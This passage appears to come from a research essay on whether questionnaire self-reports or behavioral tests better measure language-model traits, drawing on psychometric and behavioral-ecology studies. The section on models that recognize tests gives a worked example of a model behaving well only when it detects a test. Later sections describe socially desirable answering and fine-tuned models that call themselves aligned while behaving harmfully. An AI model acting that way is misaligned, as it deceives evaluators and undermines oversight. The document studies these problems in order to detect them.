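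The second premise holds for broad questionnaires but not for every self-report. Kocielnik and colleagues found that answers to narrower questions about a specific policy can predict some behaviors, such as honesty, even in a separate conversation.

### Why human tests may not transfer

A questionnaire score has a meaning because psychologists have studied how people's answers relate to their traits. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write the relationship for one question as

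answer = baseline + loading × trait + noise

A question's loading is how much the answer changes when the trait rises by one unit. A question measures a trait in the same way in two populations only if the relationship between the trait and the answer is the same in both, which psychologists call measurement invariance. Suppose one unit of extraversion raises people's agreement with "I am talkative" by 0.8 points but models' agreement by only 0.1. A 0.8-point gap in agreement would then mean a difference of one unit of extraversion between two people and eight units between two models. And if no single trait affects models' answers to all the questions about extraversion, the sum of those answers doesn't measure any one trait.

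There is evidence that the relationship does differ. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 tended to agree with opposite statements, such as being introverted and being extraverted. When the models answered a Big Five questionnaire as 100 different characters, no model's answers fell into five groups, one for each trait, as people's answers do. Newer models may answer more coherently, but researchers would have to check this before interpreting their scores.

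A human-looking score on a questionnaire isn't enough to show that a program's answers reflect a trait. If half the questions about a trait are reversed, a program that always chooses "agree" gets 4 points for half of them and 2 for the rest, for an average of 3. People's averages on one such questionnaire ranged from 2.89 to 3.66.

These objections to using human tests on models also apply to behavioral tests. Psychologists developed the card game for people, and a model that turns over many cards may do so for reasons unrelated to risk. Sühr and colleagues recommend tests designed for AI systems, but Contreras's questionnaire was such a test and still predicted little, so new questions alone aren't enough.

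### The case for questionnaires

The main evidence on the other side comes from Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. They tested 18 models and concluded that questionnaire scores were reliable and valid for some of them under specific prompts, especially larger models fine-tuned to follow instructions. To make each model's answers vary, they combined 50 short biographies with different instructions and answer formats, giving 1,250 versions of each question. They had four kinds of evidence:

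- Answers to different questions about the same trait agreed with each other.
- Scores on a 300-question Big Five test correlated with scores on a 44-question one, at an average of 0.90 for GPT-4o and about zero for Llama 2 models without instruction training. In the better models, each trait correlated more strongly with its counterpart than with other traits.
- Scores correlated as expected with 11 further questionnaires. For example, versions of a model that reported more agreeableness reported less aggression.
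- In four models, scores correlated with the personality that a text-analysis program inferred from social media posts the models wrote. The average correlation was 0.67, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

The first three compare questionnaires with each other. They show that a model can keep a character's answers coherent, but not that it behaves the way those answers describe. Serapio-García and colleagues added the posts to address this problem.

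The posts are behavior, but the researchers had instructed the models to show particular traits at one of nine levels, and used the same instructions for the questionnaire. The instructions could have produced most of the correlation. For the traits that the prompts targeted, the instructed level correlated at roughly 0.9 with the questionnaire and 0.75 with the posts. With no other link between them, questionnaire and posts would then correlate at about 0.68. The result shows that instructions affect both self-descriptions and writing style, but not that an uninstructed model's answers predict its behavior.

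This also removes most of the conflict with Han and colleagues. An instruction to be agreeable can easily make a model's posts sound warmer without making it give in more often.

### Does the conclusion follow?

The third premise is true, as studies of sticklebacks show. But repeatability only shows that a test predicts the results of repeating the same test. The first premise requires it to predict behavior in other situations too. A bank that wants to know whether a model will take risks with money needs more than the model's results in a card game. A behavioral test can fail to predict behavior elsewhere just as a questionnaire can, so researchers have to check both.

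The conclusion therefore also requires that behavior in the test predict behavior in use. When the test closely resembles the use, behavior in the test is a more plausible predictor than self-reports, but there is little direct evidence of this for language models. The argument supports using behavior as the standard for judging other measures, but it does not show that every behavioral test meets that standard.

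### Someone has to name the behavior

Even a simple count of phrases can mislead. Contreras counted phrases typical of refusals, expecting them to indicate caution, but people tended to rate the models that used more of them as less cautious (a correlation of −0.42). Ranking the models by this count would have tended to put them in the wrong order.

Language models used as observers may agree with self-reports more than people do. Contreras also had three models rate the answers for responsiveness. Their ratings correlated at 0.53 with the tested models' self-reports, while people's ratings of the same trait correlated at only 0.18. The difference was barely significant, and the study needs repeating. If the result replicates, researchers who check self-reports only against ratings by other models will overestimate how well the self-reports predict what people see.

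Carter and colleagues' advice to check a trait's name with several tests also applies to language models. Researchers can also report "changed its answer after a user objected" rather than "sycophantic", so that readers can judge whether the label fits. Questionnaires have the same problem, because someone has to decide which trait each question measures.

### Models that recognize a test

Suppose model A gives harmful answers 1 percent of the time when it recognizes a test and 20 percent of the time otherwise. If it recognizes 80 percent of tests, it will give harmful answers in 4.8 percent of all tests. Model B gives harmful answers 8 percent of the time, whether or not it is being tested. A looks safer than B in testing but gives harmful answers much more often in use. Repeating the tests won't reveal this, because A will score close to 4.8 percent each time.

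This is a serious objection to relying on tests, but it is no reason to prefer self-reports, because a questionnaire is harder to disguise than a request for help with an email. Contreras cites research in which models gave socially desirable answers to questionnaires, a bias that was stronger in more capable models. Han and colleagues acknowledge that models may have seen their tests during training, but reply that this evidently hadn't made the models' behavior match their self-descriptions. That is true, but familiarity with the tests could still have changed the behavior.

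The best reply is to treat apparent testing as a context. Researchers can give a model the same task with and without signs of a test, such as an obviously invented company, and estimate how much its behavior changes. Model A would then have a steep reaction norm and model B a flat one. Researchers can also compare test results with records of ordinary use. A model may still notice signs of a test that the researchers missed, so good behavior in tests is weaker evidence than bad behavior.

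### When an answer is itself behavior

A behavioral ecologist would count answers to a questionnaire as behavior. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) take this approach to language models in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*. They gave nine models seven questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times in each language, and analyzed failures to answer along with the scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed to give a valid answer to 1.9 percent of the questions, and DeepSeek-V3.2 failed on 37.8 percent. Both the answers and the failures were repeatable enough to identify the models. Some of the failures may be formatting errors rather than refusals, but a refusal is also behavior that researchers can observe.

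Whether a language model's answer counts as behavior or self-report depends on how researchers use it. If a model agrees that it is cautious, the answer is a sample of how it responds to questions about itself. Researchers need only show that this way of responding is repeatable to establish it as a trait. The answer becomes a self-report when they treat it as evidence of how the model handles, say, requests for medical advice, and they then need to show that it correlates with how the model handles them.

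Even the first use requires separate conversations. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (*CAPE*, 2025) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, a personality test three times, wording the answer options differently each time. Its scores matched across all three versions on 12 percent of the questions when it answered each question in a separate conversation, and on 70 percent when its earlier answers remained in the conversation. Much of the consistency in the second case came from the earlier text.

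### Causes inside the model

Two models might both refuse a request, one because it recognizes the danger and the other because it refuses anything that mentions chemicals. Repeatability can't distinguish between these causes. Researchers can now look for the cause inside a model. Han and colleagues mention "persona vectors", which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Researchers can strengthen or weaken these directions.

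These methods can explain a trait, but researchers still need behavior to find out which trait they have explained. Nadaf, for instance, had to count harmful answers to show that a subspace caused misalignment. Internal measurements can do more than explain a trait if they predict behavior in untested situations. For example, a feature that remained active while a model behaved well might indicate that the model would behave badly elsewhere. Researchers would still have to confirm the prediction by observing the model there, which is a reason to add internal measurements to the behavioral definition rather than replace it.

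### Identical and dangerous

If every model on the market followed 30 percent of harmful requests, the variance among them would be zero, and so would the repeatability. By the ecologists' definition, none of them would have a personality in this respect, although all of them would be dangerous. If instead half the models followed 0.5 percent of such requests and the other half 1.5 percent, and researchers tested each model 1,000 times, the repeatability of the models' averages would be about 0.72, even though these models would be much safer.

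Uniform populations are also a practical problem. When Sühr and colleagues gave three models the questionnaire without assigning them characters, each model's answers varied too little to analyze statistically, even at higher temperatures. Most of the nine models Shao and colleagues tested described themselves as helpful and fair, with little wish to dominate others. Companies train their models toward similar goals, so some of the most important facts about models may be what they have in common.

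Behavioral ecologists have no difficulty with this, because they don't expect personality to cover everything an animal does. If every stickleback in a lake flees from pike, that describes the population's average behavior. Researchers who study models should likewise report each model's absolute rate of a behavior, with an interval, next to the repeatability. The interval is especially important for rare behaviors. A model that gives no harmful answers in 300 independent tests could still give them about 1 percent of the time, or 10,000 times in a million such requests.

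### Self-reports checked against behavior

Researchers can still use self-reports. Asking a model how it would handle a task takes much less time than watching it work for several hours, so even a moderately accurate answer could help them decide which models to test first. The mixed position is to define traits by behavior and use self-reports to predict them where such predictions have been shown to work.

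To find out where that is, researchers would write questions about one specific behavior, ask them in separate conversations from the behavioral test, and correlate the models' average answers with their average behavior. They would then check the questions on models they hadn't used to choose the questions. With Contreras's correlation of 0.40 for verbosity, ranking two randomly chosen models by their self-reports would give the right order about 63 percent of the time. With the average correlation of 0.09, it would give the right order about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

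Researchers would have to repeat the check after further training, because training can change behavior without changing self-descriptions to match. Some of the models fine-tuned on harmful examples still described themselves as aligned, and a questionnaire validated on the original model would have missed the change. Self-reports are therefore a reasonable way to choose which models to examine more closely, but not to decide which models can safely go untested.
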